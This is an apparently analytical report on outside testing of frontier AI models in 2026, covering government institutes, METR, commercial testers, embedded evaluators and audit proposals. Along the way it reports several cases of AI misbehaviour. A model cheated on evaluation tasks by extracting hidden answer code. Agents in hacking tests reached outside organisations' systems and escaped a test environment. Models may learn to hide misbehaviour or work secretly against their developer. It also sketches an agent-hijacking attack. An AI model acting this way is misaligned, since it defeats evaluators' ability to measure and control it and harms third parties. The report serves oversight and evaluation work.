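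AISI's result could have changed the release only if OpenAI had chosen to act on it. Transformer mentioned the finding within days of the launch, so OpenAI very probably had it beforehand. The company could argue that its standard filters, which AISI had switched off, would block such attacks for ordinary users. AISI agrees that OpenAI designed the filters for this purpose but thinks isolation and monitoring may also be necessary. AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

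### CAISSI stops publishing

The American centre has also found problems that a developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the centre got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and continued testing it after release. The centre's staff found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker. They combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent and got past its protections about half the time. The attack required expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI agents.

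In July 2026, the AI Security Institute published an assessment it had carried out with the centre. The assessment found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed leading American models in hacking. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its own reports.

The centre also has no permanent director. The Associated Press reported in November that the director appointed in April lost the job within days and that the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now filling in.

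Two former officials described informal reports to the White House. Such reports need not make the findings less honest, and the president's advisers have good reason to want early warning of a dangerous model. But the reports were requested after the centre had stopped publishing, so if officials softened a finding, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with. An informal arrangement also has no written limits on what the White House may ask the staff to change.

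### New York's testing programme

New York has started its own testing programme, the first run by a US state according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. A research centre at Binghamton University will lead the work, and more than 80 scientists will contribute. They will use computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private organisations.

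The centre will have plenty of computing power but can study only what companies make public. It could repeat a published benchmark or look for weaknesses in a model that anyone can use, but it could not test an unreleased model or one with its safeguards switched off, as AISI did with Astra. The programme is therefore closer to a back-check than to pre-deployment evaluation.

When the RAISE Act takes effect, developers' published frameworks and transparency reports will give the scientists more information, but not access to models before release. Developers will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

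### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. It also answered a questionnaire about risk and let METR read the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before answering.

METR chose its own software tasks to measure the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours would complete about half the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

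Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon therefore depended mainly on how it treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
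| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model.

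METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. It did not believe Sol could fully automate AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. But METR based these conclusions partly on long-term trends and on other test results that OpenAI had shared, so they were less independent than its choice of tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, makes the stronger claim that Sol does not reach even the lower "High" level for self-improvement. METR's report, published 13 days earlier, does not settle this, because a model could be well below Critical and still be above High.

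OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

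METR's findings gave OpenAI little reason to delay Sol, and METR had no power to require a delay. If METR had reached the opposite conclusion from confidential data, OpenAI could still have released the model and stopped METR from publicly explaining why it disagreed.

METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since training could have taught the model to hide its misbehaviour. By this reasoning, Astra's lower number of flags two months later is hard to interpret. METR argues that ruling out concealment requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

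### Commercial evaluators

Developers also use commercial testers such as the security company Irregular. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three groups of tests. In one, the model tries to break into real, current software and hardware that have no deliberately planted weaknesses. Another simulates a multi-stage attack, and the third covers narrower skills such as avoiding detection.

Artificial exercises may be easier than anything an attacker would face, and testing real products avoids this weakness. Irregular also praises OpenAI's commitment to testing in its report. The praise is weak evidence, because OpenAI can choose a different tester next time, but readers can judge the tests separately.

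### What became of the promise to embed evaluators?

Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

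Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Faculty would not meet.

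In October, Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says the team has six people, which he considers far too few to audit such a company. They could spend most of their time reading internal documents. This is a good reason not to treat their work as a complete audit, but six people who can choose what to examine could still investigate a few important claims thoroughly.

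In negotiations over what evaluators could publish, both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control as late as 5 October, people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it would reserve the right to approve reports by new ones. If Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, counts as new, Anthropic could have the final say over Faculty's reports. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information rather than approve the full text.

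The companies' concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator could carry one developer's methods to another. One proposal would forbid evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to whole evaluation organisations, each would depend on a single developer.

Even where outsiders have access, employees may hesitate to speak to them. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If employees are afraid to speak, an embedded evaluator would learn less from them, even with access to every document.

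On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Depending on the evaluation, the four organisations can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the researchers responsible.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the company would notice. They will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

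Apollo has also agreed to publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it may also keep an employee's true account out of the report.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which is a weaker standard. The programme is also slow compared with the company's releases. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after publishing Sol's system card, and at that pace it could release two more models before Apollo finishes. Apollo's findings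 may come too late for those two models but could improve later ones.

### Who answers when a test harms outsiders?

In 2026, AI agents reached systems belonging to outside organisations during several hacking tests. In some cases the testers had set up the test badly, and in another the agents broke out of their test environment.

| Test | Who set it up? | Who ran it? | Who disclosed it first? | Who answered for it? |
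|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's test of several models | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI, which also asked METR for a review |
| OpenAI's internal test | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered | OpenAI, with reports by METR and Redwood Research |
| Anthropic's tests | An outside party supplied the environment | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with an investigation by METR |

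UK AISI ran its test 122 times, and in ten runs agents acted against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with Sol. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task seem unsolvable within the permitted limits.

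The activity had gone on for up to three days when AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. The team found it through general monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for that particular test. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no lasting harm but admitted it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

AISI controlled every stage of its own test, so it was clearly responsible for the mistake. Responsibility was more divided in Anthropic's case, because a misconfiguration had left an outside party's test environment connected to the internet. When one organisation builds an environment and another runs tests in it, each may assume the other has checked the connection. The party running the test is best placed to make the final check because it can refuse to start.

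Testers also need supervision. In these cases, METR has done much of the supervising while also evaluating models for the same developers. It is reviewing AISI's incident at AISI's invitation, and it needs OpenAI and Anthropic to keep giving it access. METR may be entirely fair, but a permanent investigator with a legal right to the evidence would not depend on an invitation.

### Two views of what the developer should decide

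The Frontier Model Forum sees outside testing as a supplement to the developer's own work. It distinguishes three purposes:

- **Confirmation:** outsiders repeat the developer's tests or check its reasoning.
- **Robustness:** they try other methods or attack the model's safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** they help the developer's staff with work that needs special expertise, such as biology.

A robustness assessment is more likely than a confirmation to find a danger that the developer never considered. For one kind of robustness work, however, the Forum would also accept company staff who are "sufficiently independent" of the team that ran the original tests. Those staff might know the model better than an outsider, but they would still work for the developer.

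*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a larger role for outsiders and four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best current practice, mostly limited to a particular system and dependent on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential evidence, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
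| 3 | Fewer untested assumptions and a fuller examination of the company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Strong enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's evaluation of Sol seems closest to level 1, because it examined one model and relied partly on OpenAI's data. Apollo's work inside OpenAI could come closer to level 2. Level 4 would require ruling out that OpenAI was withholding important evidence, and Apollo could not do that even with six people inside the company.

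The two proposals would leave different decisions to the developer.

| Decision | Frontier Model Forum | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| When to bring in outsiders | Developer chooses | Periodic audits, with further reviews after releases and serious incidents |
| What to examine | Mainly models and their safeguards | The whole company, including models it uses only internally |
| How to test | Developer's methods for confirmation, assessor's for robustness | Auditor chooses |
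| How much to disclose to the tester | The minimum necessary | Enough for the chosen level of assurance |
| What the public sees | Rules still to be developed | A summary or redacted report |
| Whether to release | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |

The Forum has a good argument for limiting access, since every extra person who handles a model's secrets could leak them. But if the developer decides what information is necessary, it can withhold evidence that its tests were inadequate. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes controlling leaks in other ways, such as letting only some auditors see the most sensitive material and having them view it on the company's premises.

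Both proposals come from people with an interest in the result. The Forum represents developers, and several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that could conduct the audits. But the case for level 2 does not depend on trusting either group. OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra and AISI's attack test gave conflicting results on which model behaved better, and explaining the conflict would require the kind of internal evidence that level 2 provides.

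### Are public testers better than private ones?

Neither public nor private testers have a general advantage in access. UK AISI and METR both rely on developers' cooperation, and both have tested model versions with fewer restrictions than the public ones. Embedded private evaluators may now see more of a company's training records than either government institute. Governments have an advantage when a test uses classified information, which is reflected in the three-step rule. They can also require access by law, as the EU has done.

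Which tester is best qualified depends more on the test than on who employs them. A government can contribute intelligence about real attackers, while METR specialises in long software tasks and Irregular in hacking. AISI used both government and private expertise to create Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

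Zero Energy also shows how hard it is for testers to keep up. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. In results published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while Sol always failed. If the 12 attempts were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The test can therefore distinguish Sol from the newer models, but testers will struggle to use it to tell whether the next model is even better.

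Running the test was much cheaper than building it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, so 12 typical runs would cost about $2,000. A second evaluator could repeat the test cheaply if AISI shared it. Results for Astra arrived almost three months after its release, so a faster tester would mainly need to have difficult tests ready before the model arrived. Private testers do not seem to have solved this problem either, since Sol was too capable for some of METR's tasks.

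Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI had switched off internet access this time, but another misconfiguration gave the models more access to the simulated network than AISI intended. A repeat would also need to correct this mistake. The network had no human defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. The results show that the models could break into this network under these conditions, but not that they could break into a well-defended company's network.

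Financial independence does not guarantee that the public will hear what a tester finds. UK AISI published an unfavourable result about Astra and a detailed account of its own mistakes, but CAISSI has stopped publishing, and OpenAI could have blocked part of METR's report on Sol. A legal right to publish safety findings, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details, would make public and private testers more independent.
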